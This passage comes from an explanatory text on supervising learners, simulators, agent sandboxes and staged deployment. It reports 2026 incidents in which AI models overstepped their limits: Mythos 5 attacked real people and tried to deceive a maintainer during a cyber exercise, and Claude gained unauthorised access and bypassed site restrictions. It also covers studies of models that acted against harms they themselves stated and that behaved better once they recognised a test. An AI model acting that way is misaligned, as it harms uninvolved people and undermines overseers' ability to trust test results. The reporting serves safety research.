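Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, tested this kind of supervision on three Atari games. They chose one outcome in each game to count as a catastrophe: moving the paddle too close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting one's own defences in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level of Road Runner. For the first four and a half hours, one researcher watched every frame of a slowed-down game and replaced any catastrophic action with a safe one. They then trained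 a program, the Blocker, to imitate these decisions and take over the supervision with the game running at full speed.

Without supervision, the learner caused more than ten thousand catastrophes in each game. Supervision prevented all catastrophes in Pong and Space Invaders, and the learner still played well. In Road Runner, supervision reduced the death rate from 0.005 per frame to 0.0001, which is still a hundred deaths in a million frames.

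An earlier version of the Road Runner Blocker worked well for 16 million frames before deaths rose almost to the unsupervised rate. The learner could score more by dying at the right moment, because it then got to repeat part of the first level. The Blocker had stopped the usual way of doing this, so the learner instead waited in the top right corner for the Coyote to catch it. That position looked unlike anything in the Blocker's training data. The researchers then checked the 20,000 frames they had labelled and found mistakes. They spent twenty minutes correcting them and retrained the Blocker, which cut the death rate to a twentieth of its previous level.

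Saunders and colleagues also tried punishing catastrophes heavily without blocking them, and the learner never stopped causing them. In Pong, this seems to be because the learner kept forgetting what it had learned. Once it had mostly stopped making the mistake, further training made it forget to avoid it, and it had to make the mistake again to relearn. The Blocker therefore had to stay in place permanently.

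How much human time this takes depends on how often the learner tries something dangerous. In Pong, the Blocker needed about 120 examples of catastrophic actions. One frame in 166 contained such an action, and the supervisor took 0.8 seconds per frame, so collecting the examples took a little over four hours. A learner that already avoided most catastrophes would attempt one about every 100,000 frames, and collecting the same 120 examples would take 110 days. For a harder game, Montezuma's Revenge, the researchers estimated at least a year.

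Their test was easy in some respects. They chose only catastrophes that a last-moment correction could prevent, and the supervisors had designed the experiment and knew exactly what to look for. Later robotics systems have used human takeovers in harder physical tasks, but according to *UniIntervene++* (2026), the operator generally still has to watch the robot, decide when to step in and correct it. That paper proposes giving these jobs to a second learning program and keeping the human as a backup.

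### How closely people watch

People still do most of the checking of AI agents in commercial use. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed systems, 68% of which ran for at most ten steps before a human intervened. Systems with similar accuracy can need different amounts of checking. The same paper cites two systems whose unaided accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. The system that needed less review is presumably better at picking out the cases it is likely to get wrong.

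Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, used to ask most users for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so the approval rate alone does not prove carelessness. But when Anthropic tested whether people would notice dangerous commands, they stopped only 143 of 1,053, or 13.6%, according to the website Hyrax. The rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% once people had seen 50 or more requests. An automated classifier stopped 89%, and its performance did not decline over the session.

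Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was making automated review the default, so it had a reason to present them. But the decline within a session fits what other companies report. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that both Perplexity and Anthropic regard this "approval fatigue" as a core vulnerability. Little other evidence is available to compare with the test. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) finds that most work is either conceptual or based on artificial checking tasks, and that researchers are only beginning to study how people supervise AI in real settings.

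People may supervise better when they have fewer and larger decisions to make. Hyrax reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's plans, compared with 3% of its individual requests. Some of the plan rejections are probably matters of taste, but they suggest that people read the plans. The Singapore Consensus cites Anthropic's finding that experienced users approve actions automatically more often than beginners do, but also interrupt the agent more often. A low refusal rate can therefore mean either that a supervisor has stopped paying attention or that they are watching the work as a whole and stepping in when necessary.

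In these theorems, every mentor answers the hundred-thousandth question as well as the first. If real mentors behave like Anthropic's testers, a learner that asks 100,000 questions in long sessions will get most of its answers from people who give them little attention. *Learning to Trust* (2025) suggests penalizing the learner for each question or capping the number, partly because too many requests may make the advice worse. But asking less often leaves more decisions to a learner that may be wrong. The safest number of questions therefore depends on how quickly the mentor tires.

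*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that people who oversee automated work may gradually lose the skills they need to judge it. A learner that works as intended and asks fewer questions each year could therefore leave its mentor out of practice when a hard case comes up.

### When the mentor is wrong or late

Plaut and colleagues measure the learner against its mentor, so low regret means only that the learner is about as safe as the mentor. If the mentor would cause a catastrophe once in ten million steps, it has about a 90% chance of getting through a million steps safely, and a learner with a regret of 0.01 has about an 89% chance. If the mentor would cause one every 100,000 steps, its chance falls to about 1 in 22,000, and even a regret of zero would offer almost no protection. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better to avoid a high-stakes application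 altogether if it has no mentor who is almost always safe.

Kosoy's learner can keep repeating a mistake that its adviser made only once. If the adviser takes a shortcut with a 1% chance of a fatal fall and survives, the learner assumes that a sane adviser would never have taken it if it were a trap. It therefore drops every hypothesis in which the shortcut is a trap, and may then take it every day. Cohen and Hutter's guarantee has a similar gap, because it covers only events that have never happened. Once the mentor has caused an accident, the guarantee no longer rules out the agent causing the next one.

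A mentor who approves the learner's proposals can also mistakenly accept one that only looks right. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people cannot reliably catch an agent's errors by reviewing its output alone and need to follow its work as it happens. That takes much more time than answering occasional questions, and Liaw and Plaut already give the cost of a capable mentor as a reason to study learners that abstain instead of asking.

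The mentor also has to answer in time. The theory assumes that nothing changes until the answer arrives, and Saunders and colleagues slowed their games down to give their supervisor time to respond. A car travelling at 20 metres per second covers 16 metres in the 0.8 seconds the supervisor needed for one frame of Pong, and a remote operator looking at an unfamiliar street will need longer. The car needs a safe place to slow down or stop until the answer arrives.

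## Simulators and sandboxes

A simulated car that gets no answer from its operator in time can crash without hurting anyone, and its developer can restart it a second later. The learner still learns about dangers by running into them, but the damage happens in a model of the world. Castellano and colleagues' robot learned to avoid walls this way. How far such practice can replace real violations depends on how closely the model matches the world and whether the learner's actions stay inside the simulation.

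### What a simulator has to contain

At each step, a simulator computes what happens next from the current situation and the learner's action. A driving simulator needs a model of how the car moves and how other road users react to it. It also needs simulated sensor readings, a set of starting situations, and a rule for which outcomes count as violations. If the rule counts only collisions, the learner gets no penalty for passing a stopped school bus.

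During training, the learner drives through very many of these situations and adjusts its policy to avoid the penalties. The developer then freezes the policy, tests it in situations not used in training, and counts the violations.

The developer then has to carry the policy over to real roads, which never behave exactly like the simulated ones. One method is to match the simulator to real measurements, for example by braking a real car on several surfaces and adjusting the simulated grip until the stopping distances agree. Another is to vary the conditions the developer is unsure of while the system trains in the simulator. Suppose the car travels at 20 metres per second, and its brakes slow it by 3 to 8 metres per second each second, depending on the road. It needs between 25 and 67 metres to stop. A learner that trains on the whole range, and can't tell which road it is on, has to leave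 67 metres everywhere, which keeps it safe on wet roads but makes it needlessly slow on dry ones.

The learner can also keep learning in the real world, as Wendl and colleagues' race car did. Simulator error explains only part of the car's improvement on the real track, because the researchers deliberately started it with a cautious policy.

### The price of certainty in a perfect simulator

Suppose the learner can start the simulator in any state, try any action, and see a next state drawn with exactly the right probabilities. Lu and Yi (2026) prove in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* that the learner may still need an enormous number of samples before it can return a policy that is sufficiently likely to be safe.

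Their definition of safety gives each run a budget for harm and limits the share of runs that may exceed it. This is stricter than the limit on averages that Liu and colleagues use. A warehouse robot that bumps into shelves 50 times on one shift and never on the other 99 averages 0.5 bumps per shift, so it could meet a limit on the average despite one very bad shift.

The learner must return a policy that truly stays within the permitted rate, without even a small excess. The policy must also earn nearly as much as the best policy that stays below the rate by some margin, and the learner must manage both with a probability of at least two-thirds. In the worst case, the number of samples this takes is at least on the order of

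S × A × (H³/ε² + H/margin²),

where S is the number of states, A the number of actions, H the effective length of a run and ε the allowed shortfall in reward.

The margin is squared because halving the error in an estimate takes four times as many runs. Suppose the permitted rate is 10% and a policy's true rate is 9%. Reducing the typical error in the estimated rate to half a percentage point, which is half the margin, takes about 3,300 simulated runs. If the true rate is 9.9%, reducing the error to half the margin takes about 360,000. The factor S × A appears because the learner doesn't know in advance which policy it will choose, so in the worst case it has to study every action in every state.

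The table applies the formula to a problem with 1,000 states, ten actions and runs of about 100 steps, where the learner may fall up to 1% short of the largest possible reward. Lu and Yi do not give the constant in front of the formula, and the table sets it to 1.

| Margin below the permitted rate | Samples needed | Time at a million samples a second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 20 billion | about 6 hours |
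| 0.1 points | 1 trillion | about 12 days |
| 0.01 points | 100 trillion | about 3 years |

None of these samples hurts anybody, so reaching certainty requires only computing time. Real problems also have structure that the worst case lacks, which can make them easier. But a camera image alone has far more than 1,000 possible states, and finding a policy right at the edge of what is permitted takes much more computing time.

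If the permitted rate of exceeding the budget is zero, no stricter limit can be set as a margin, because a rate cannot be negative. No number of runs within budget can show that a policy's rate is zero.

Lu and Yi also describe an algorithm that needs little more than the minimum number of samples, as long as each action has only a few possible results and somebody can solve the remaining planning problem. It judges each policy by the most dangerous world that fits the samples. If no policy passes, it returns "unresolved" instead of its best guess, which seems right for a safety test.

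### Testing where the danger is

Most simulated driving is uneventful, so most of the computing time is wasted. *Rare-event* methods make dangerous situations more common in the test, then adjust the results to account for the higher frequency.

Suppose another driver cuts in sharply in one of every 10,000 encounters, and the car under test crashes in 2% of those cases, or two crashes per million encounters. A developer who wants to see a hundred crashes, enough to estimate the rate to within about 10%, has to simulate 50 million encounters. But the developer can instead make the other driver cut in sharply in 50% of encounters. The car then crashes in 1% of encounters, so a hundred crashes take only 10,000 encounters. Because cut-ins are now 5,000 times too common, each crash is counted as one five-thousandth of a crash. The estimate is still two crashes per million encounters, but it takes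 one five-thousandth as many simulated encounters.

Nobody can list every dangerous manoeuvre in real traffic by hand. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense Reinforcement Learning for Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles*, trained simulated drivers to find them, using only the critical moments from records of ordinary driving. They then tested a real automated car, surrounded by simulated vehicles, on highway and urban test tracks. Testing this way was 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than evaluating the car through ordinary driving.

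The correction is only as accurate as the frequencies it uses. If sharp cut-ins really happen once in 2,000 encounters, the estimate of two crashes per million is five times too low, and running more simulations will not reveal the error. The method also speeds up the search only for dangers that the simulator can produce.

### Hazards that nobody put in

A learner in a simulator can discover combinations of events that its builders never thought of, such as a cyclist swerving just as the sun blinds the camera, but it can't discover hazards that the simulator doesn't model. For example, if a simulator treats standing water of any depth as wet road, cars will drive through it thousands of times without trouble, and the learner will conclude that driving into water is safe.

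Lu and Yi's certainty applies only to the simulator. As in Heaven or Hell, the learner has the same experience there whether or not deep water stops real cars, so it learns the same policy either way, even after a trillion simulated runs.

A simulator built from records of careful drivers has the same blind spot as the accident-free data that Xue and colleagues studied.

Even small simulator errors can use up a margin. If the simulator gets the next state wrong once in 10,000 steps, the chance of at least one error in a 100-step run is about 1%, so the true violation rate can be a percentage point higher than the simulated one. That would cancel the margin in the first row of the table. Training may also steer a learner toward the errors, because a dangerous shortcut that looks safe in the simulator can earn more reward. Saunders and colleagues' Road Runner learner similarly exploited a gap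 in its Blocker.

### Sandboxes for AI agents

AI agents are programs built on language models that carry out long tasks by running commands and using other software. They do much of their work on the internet, which is difficult to simulate, so testers often let an agent use real software inside a *sandbox*, an enclosed environment meant to keep its actions from affecting anything outside. (A "regulatory sandbox" is something else, a supervised trial of a product under special legal arrangements.) Violations that stay inside the sandbox do no harm, and testers can learn from them. In 2026, however, several reached outside it, and so were no different from violations in ordinary use.

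The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, measures how well AI models carry out cyberattacks by asking them to find a protected piece of data on a simulated network. In July 2026, it ran one such exercise 122 times with seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, models went beyond the exercise in ten of those runs and took 19 actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and to deceive its maintainer, who refused the code.

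AISI found no resulting harm, although some actions had limited effects outside the test. It also acknowledges that several attempts narrowly failed because a person was alert, not because of any technical barrier.

No model had broken out of its sandbox. AISI had deliberately left the internet connection on and switched off the developers' safeguards against cyberattacks to see the most that the models could do. It had accepted this risk with earlier, weaker models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. Faulty instructions in some runs also led the model to believe that the exercise had no permitted solution, but it behaved the same way in some runs where the instructions were sound. The behaviour began on 25 July. AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual traffic on 28 July, and staff stopped every run within an hour.

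AISI then worked with GitHub, which hosts the project, to remove what the model had left behind. AISI now expects staff to justify internet access for each test instead of granting it by default. It is also adding finer network controls, checks that each task has a proper solution, and monitoring that can block an action during a test.

### When the walls have a hole

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during Anthropic's own tests. One outside partner had built all four tests. The instructions told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the open internet.

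When a model is falsely assured that every target is simulated, the sandbox has failed and the model's own restraint is weakened too. Suppose a sandbox leaves a real target reachable in one test out of 1,000, and a model attacks a target it believes is real in one case out of 100. If these were independent, the model would attack a real target once in 100,000 tests. But a model told that every target is simulated might attack half the time, because attacking is the task it was given, and the rate would then be once in 2,000 tests.

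The four cases also show that a count of incidents depends heavily on the search. Anthropic found three of them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. The scan missed a group of tests that also had internet access, and staff found the fourth case, from January, only in August, while collecting transcripts for METR, an outside evaluator. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

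Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes an automatic check that looks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. A review of recent tests also found other mistakes in how sandboxes were set up. Models had used some of these mistakes, but had not compromised anything outside the sandboxes.

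The next set of cases was milder. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reported that Claude had run commands on a server through a software flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and worked around restrictions on access to data and web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. The company says the known cases had minimal real-world impact, and that it notified each agency and briefed the White House.

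Anthropic has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. The tests can no longer reach live websites, but they are also less like real use. The change presumably does not prevent actions like those Claude took while Anthropic's staff were using it for ordinary work, which often requires web access.

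### Would not, or could not

After the July incident, AISI's researchers asked whether it was a freak event. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) put eight models through 100 simulated cybersecurity exercises with no internet connection. Each exercise began with a summary of failed attempts and offered a way to attack an outsider uninvolved in the task. The table shows the share of runs in which a model tried to deliver malicious code to such an outsider, and the main reason that appeared in its reasoning when it did not.

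| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
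| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both had zero incidents, but GPT-5.5 held back mainly because it predicted that the attack would be difficult. A more capable model with the same tendencies might have attacked. A count of zero incidents is therefore of little use without knowing why the model didn't attack.

The simulated rates are well above those in the real exercise, where Mythos 5 took some unsanctioned action in 21% of its runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 3%. The difference doesn't cleanly measure the gap between simulation and reality, because the simulated exercises were chosen to tempt the models and the simulated rates cover a narrower kind of act. The simulation did correctly show a higher rate for Mythos 5 than for GPT-5.6 Sol.

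### Calling an act harmful and still doing it

During the July incident, Mythos 5 described the people it was targeting as simulated characters. Järviniemi and colleagues tested whether the incident was an honest mistake that better information would have prevented. In a long task, a model works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers took Mythos 5's summary from just before it submitted the malicious code and added evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. Then they either let the model continue, while a second program imitated the internet's responses, or asked it about the maintainer.

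After about four such additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was outside its task. Yet when it continued with the task, it attacked in every run observed, even with 16 additions. When the researchers added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Five of the six other models in this experiment also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked, they said an attack would do harm. For some of them, this result depends on how the question is worded. When the question was only whether the maintainer was real, just three models, including Mythos 5, showed a clear gap between what they answered and what they did.

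Anthropic had seen something similar in its own incidents. When the company edited a transcript to show more clearly that the targets were not simulated, Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater chance of real harm but still took offensive actions.

The model often had poor reasons for thinking its targets were simulated. In one common example, it inferred that a project's maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. But human programmers use such assistants too, so the file is no evidence either way. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, and every one they observed pointed towards the conclusion that the target was simulated and the attack could go ahead. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect it comes from training that rewards finishing tasks, though they had too little information about that training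 to be sure.

This bears on whether a developer can make a learner safe by giving it the constraint in advance. Mythos 5 could state the relevant knowledge when asked, but it did not act on it. A test made up of questions about right and wrong would have missed the problem. The safety filter discussed earlier checks the action itself, so it does not depend on the learner's cooperation.

### Systems that recognise a test

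A model that mistakes a real situation for a test may do damage that it would otherwise have avoided. A model may also recognise a test and behave better in it than it will after release. In an earlier experiment, Anthropic told Claude to decide, before acting, whether it was in a test. Claude misbehaved more when it concluded that the situation was real than when it concluded that it was in a test.

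Suppose a model recognises nine out of ten tests and always behaves well in those, but misbehaves in 10% of the situations it takes to be real. Testers will see it misbehave in 1% of tests, a tenth of the rate they should expect in use. If the model recognises every test, they will see no misbehaviour. They are then in the same position as the learner in Heaven or Hell, because a model that is safe and a model that is safe only in tests produce the same results, and more tests of the same kind cannot distinguish them.

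This makes the lower half of the table hard to interpret. In just 2% of its runs, Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was in a test of its alignment, meaning whether it keeps to what people intend. The newer Claude models, which rarely or never attacked, raised this possibility much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't say whether those models have become safer or better at recognizing tests. GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, might have attacked less if its victims had seemed real, since it stated in 89% of its runs that the results it was getting were fabricated.

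The model was right that nobody would be hurt by these attacks, but Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model says it is in a simulation. The July incident is a good reason to agree, because there the model said the same thing about real people. Good behaviour deserves more suspicion. It is the strongest evidence in runs where the model showed no sign of suspecting a test, and even then only if its written reasoning reflects what drives its actions.

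Testers can try to make their tests harder to recognise, but many small details reveal a sandbox. In April 2026, AISI reported on an agent it had placed in a sandbox on its research platform, with measures to hide where the agent was. The agent identified the institute by name, inferred the identity of one of the people running it, and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research. AISI (2026) now holds that a test environment must prevent harm even if the model behaves unexpectedly.

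## Staged deployment and correction after incidents

No simulator or sandbox contains every danger, so a system will encounter some of them for the first time in ordinary use. *Staged deployment* limits how much harm the system can do before anybody notices. The developer releases it to a few users, or under close supervision, and widens its use or loosens the supervision only after seeing the results.

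### A cap on exposure

The expected number of incidents in a stage is the incident rate multiplied by the number of uses. The developer doesn't know the rate in advance but can choose the number of uses. If a prescribing program makes a harmful error for one patient in 50, a stage of 100 patients will lead to an average of two such errors, and an immediate release to 100,000 patients will lead to an average of 2,000.

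A small first stage helps most when a fault takes a long time to fix. In an earlier example, 3,000 cars each took one unsafe action a day and together caused about ninety damaging events in the thirty days before a fix. A first stage of 100 cars would cause about three in the same time.

Staging does not lower the violation floor, though. However many cars there are, they will take this unsafe action a thousand times, on average, before it first does damage. A fleet of 3,000 cars reaches that number in eight hours, and a fleet of 100 reaches it in ten days. A developer who widens the release after one week without damage has learned little, because 100 cars with the fault have about a 50% chance of such a week.

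### The rule of three

If each use of a system causes an incident with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of N uses in a row without an incident is (1 − p)^N, which is close to e^(−pN) when p is small. This chance falls to 5% when pN equals the natural logarithm of 20, which is about 3. So if p were above 3/N, there would have been less than a 5% chance of N uses without an incident. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*, and 3/N is the upper limit on p at 95% confidence. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

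This does not mean there is a 95% chance that the rate is below 3/N, because that chance also depends on how plausible a high rate was before the test began.

The same reasoning gives a limit when the record contains a few incidents.

| Incidents in N uses | Upper limit on the rate at 95% confidence | Limit for 500 uses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/N | 0.6% |
| 1 | 4.7/N | 0.9% |
| 2 | 6.3/N | 1.3% |
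| 3 | 7.8/N | 1.6% |

The rule also shows how fast stages can safely grow. After N uses without an incident, M more uses could still bring up to 3M/N incidents on average. That is up to three incidents if the new stage is as large as all the earlier ones combined, and up to thirty if it is ten times as large. Adding 1,000 patients after the first 100 therefore risks as many incidents as adding a million after the first 100,000.

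This assumes that reviewers see every incident and that later uses resemble earlier ones. If reviewers catch only half of the errors, the limit doubles to 6/N. It also assumes that the system stays the same, so the count restarts after any update that might change the relevant behaviour.

### Utah's acne pilot

On 5 October 2026, the company Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in Utah in which an AI system prescribes topical treatments for mild to moderate acne. The system chooses from preapproved treatments using photographs of the face and structured clinical data, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). For the first 100 patients, a physician must approve each prescription before it goes out. In the second stage, the system issues prescriptions without prior approval and a physician reviews them daily. In the third, physicians check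 only a weekly sample.

In KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, the company's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, said the second stage covers roughly the next 500 patients. In other accounts, it ends at the 500th patient overall. The difference hardly changes the arithmetic, since a record with no errors would put the error rate below 0.6% after 500 patients and below 0.5% after 600. After the first stage of 100 patients, such a record would only put the rate below 3%, so the next 500 patients could still receive up to 15 harmful prescriptions on average.

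These limits mean little until someone defines an error. Nolla says licensed clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in real cases. If every disagreement counted as an error, and clinicians disagreed 4% of the time, the first stage would have less than a 2% chance of finishing without one. In the second stage, about 20 patients would get a recommendation a clinician would not have made. Many of those differences are probably harmless, since two doctors may well prefer different creams. If only serious reactions counted, a clean record would be much more likely, but a clean record across 600 patients could not rule out a reaction rate of one in 200.

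Fadul also told KSL that the company had tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand. If that many cases had produced no errors, the limit would fall to 0.03%, but the agreement figure does not show how many of the disputed recommendations would have done harm.

In the first stage, the number of patients harmed measures the combined performance of the system and its physician, so a low number may only mean that the physician corrected the system's mistakes. The rate at which the physician changed prescriptions is more useful because it estimates what the system would have done alone.

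Errors could build up in the third stage. If the system issues 1,000 prescriptions a week, 0.5% of them wrong, and physicians check 20 of each week's prescriptions, they will find a wrong one every ten weeks on average. By then, about 50 patients will have received a wrong prescription. Patients also report on their progress each week, which should reveal some errors sooner, and Nolla sends the state monthly reports on patient numbers and outcomes.

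Utah has suspended some of its licensing rules for the pilot but has not waived the company's liability. The state's agreement with the company, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), bars Nolla from using its terms of service to disclaim responsibility for medical harm the system causes. That gives the company a reason to look for errors beyond the scheduled reviews. Fadul hopes eventually to treat patients from the age of 13, but the pilot is open only to adults, so it would provide weaker evidence for minors.

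### Deciding in advance when to stop

A deployment stage limits harm only if someone is ready to end it. In *Regulatory Relief for AI-in-Healthcare Products*, the Utah Department of Commerce asks applicants to state the benchmarks for moving to the next phase and a procedure for going back a phase if results get worse. It helps to set these before the first patient, because a company that sets them after an incident can usually find a reason to discount it.

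Any stopping rule will sometimes halt a good system and sometimes let a bad one through. The table gives the chance that each of three rules would halt a stage of 500 patients, assuming that reviewers catch every error.

| Rule | True error rate 0.1% | True error rate 0.3% | True error rate 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at the first error | 39% | 78% | 99% |
| Stop at the third error | 1% | 19% | 88% |
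| Stop at the fifth error | under 0.1% | 2% | 56% |

If an error rate of 0.1% is acceptable and 1% is not, stopping at the third error separates the two fairly well. Stopping at the first error would halt an acceptable system in about two stages out of five. No rule distinguishes 0.1% from 0.3% well with only 500 patients.

Utah's medical licensing board has already called for the suspension of one pilot, in which another company, Doctronic, uses AI to renew existing prescriptions. According to Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, physicians review renewals for the first 250 patients as they happen and for the next 1,000 afterwards. News From The States reports that state officials refused to suspend the pilot because it was still in its first phase, with a practitioner approving every renewal, and they had received no reports of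 serious safety incidents. They can still change or cancel it if it misses its safety benchmarks.

The officials' argument about exposure is reasonable for the first phase, when a mistake reaches a patient only if a practitioner misses it, but it doesn't justify starting the next phase. Even 250 renewals without an error would still be consistent with an error rate of up to 1.2%, or as many as 12 errors among the next 1,000 patients.

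A clean record would also be weak evidence of safety against one known danger. Outside testers had reported possible weaknesses when someone deliberately tries to mislead the system. Honest patients will rarely trigger such a weakness, however many use the system, but someone who wants drugs for the wrong reasons may look for it. The rule of three doesn't apply when someone chooses the bad cases on purpose.

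### Trials that accept harm to find a dose

Early-stage cancer trials use incidents to decide what to do next, as well as when to stop. The doctors want the highest dose that patients can tolerate, because many cancer drugs are more effective at higher doses. They usually can't find that dose without causing some serious side effects.

In the traditional "3 + 3" design, doctors give a low dose to three patients. If none has a serious side effect, they raise the dose for the next three. If one does, they treat three more patients at the same dose and raise it only if none of those has one. If two or more patients at a dose have serious side effects, the doctors stop raising it and return to a lower dose. The more toxic a dose is, the less likely they are to raise it further.

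| True rate of serious side effects | Chance of moving to a higher dose |
|---|---|
| 10% | 91% |
| 20% | 71% |
| 30% | 49% |
| 40% | 31% |
| 50% | 17% |

The groups are far too small to prove a dose safe. If three patients have no side effects, that rules out only side-effect rates above 63%, at 95% confidence. The design relies instead on raising the dose in steps, so that a patient rarely gets a dose much more toxic than the previous one.

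The *continual reassessment method*, which O'Quigley, Pepe and Fisher proposed in 1990, makes the accepted rate of harm explicit. Suppose the doctors choose a target of 25%. They start with an estimate of the side-effect rate at each dose and revise all the estimates after each result. They give the next patient the dose whose estimated rate is closest to 25%. The doctors know before they begin that if they treat 24 patients near the target, about six will have serious side effects. If they aimed for none, they would probably settle on a dose too weak to help anyone.

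This works for cancer drugs partly because the patients have agreed to take part, most have a disease that standard treatment no longer controls, and they may benefit from the drug. Doctors can also treat many of the side effects, although some are fatal. A child who gets off a school bus in front of a driverless car hasn't agreed to the risk. The trials therefore show that people can openly set an accepted rate of harm in advance and learn from the harm that occurs, but they don't justify using the same rate elsewhere.

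### How many miles prove that a car is safe?

A staged release involves too few uses to measure the rate of rare harms. The US has had about 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. By the rule of three, a fleet of driverless cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher. Kalra and Paddock made this calculation in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND study, and found that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

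If one death occurs, the requirement rises to about 435 million miles, and with two it rises to about 580 million. Measuring the death rate takes much more driving than showing that it is below a limit. Estimating the rate to within 20% requires about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate.

Waymo has now driven enough miles for the first of these figures to matter. According to NHTSA, its cars passed 100 million miles in July 2025 and were adding about two million a week that autumn. At that pace, the total would have reached about 245 million miles by early December 2026. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports a fleet of 4,488 cars, almost 50% more than at the time of the school-bus recall, so the true total may well have passed 275 million.

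However, those miles belong to many different versions of the software. The release behind the school-bus fault was in broad use for about seven weeks before its replacement began to roll out. At two million miles a week, that is 14 million miles, and even zero deaths over that distance could not rule out a death rate about 20 times the human one. No release is in use long enough to be shown safe from its death count alone. Adding up miles across releases makes sense only if each update leaves the car at least as safe as before, and the August release made it less safe around school buses.

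The human figure also covers every kind of road and vehicle, while robotaxis drive mostly in cities. Somebody has to decide whether to count a death when a speeding driver hits a stationary robotaxi from behind.

Less severe harms provide evidence much sooner. If human drivers had one injury crash per million miles, for example, three million miles without one would be enough to show that a fleet was no worse, and Waymo's cars drive that far in less than two weeks. Waymo says its cars have fewer injury crashes than human drivers, and they have driven more than enough miles to test this. The main remaining question is whether the comparison uses similar roads and counts the same kinds of crash.

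### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo released the software with the school-bus fault in stages. NHTSA records that the August release reached the fleet broadly in mid-September, about a week before the first known violation. A small early stage could easily have missed the fault, because the 12 known citations took seven weeks to accumulate even with the whole fleet involved. At that rate, a twentieth of the cars running the release for its first four weeks would have produced about a third of a citation on average.

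The code that makes a car move out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles was older than the August release and had not caused this behaviour before. It became dangerous only when combined with the new prediction method, so testing either part alone might not have revealed the problem.

The first federal investigation began on 17 October and concerned a single event in Atlanta. But NHTSA judged it very likely that there had been others, because the cars were driving so many miles.

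Cameras on Austin's school buses record vehicles that pass illegally. Waymo finished installing its fix on 17 November. When Topka wrote to the company on 24 November, the school district had documented 19 violations by Waymo cars. Five of them happened in November, and another violation followed on 1 December, according to CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school-bus passings in Texas*.

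On 2 December, Waymo's safety board reviewed the problem, including how often human drivers pass school buses illegally, and decided on a recall, which the company announced three days later. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo believed its recent fixes were enough to improve safety, and that it would not suspend service around schools, although the Texas authorities had asked it to. The cars already had the new software, so the recall filed on 10 December did not change how they drove.

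Wired reported in March 2026 that Waymo had also held a session to collect data from parked school buses. A car can learn from parked buses what flashing lights and stop arms look like, but not how drivers and children behave around a bus in traffic.

The violations continued. On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin approached a school bus that was picking up children on the other side of the road. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the US agency that investigates transport accidents, states that the Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop. Three other cars then passed the bus, and the Waymo car sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" After a fourth car went past, the assistant, in Michigan, replied "No", although the bus had its red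 lights flashing and two stop arms out. The Waymo car drove on and the car behind it followed, but nobody was hurt.

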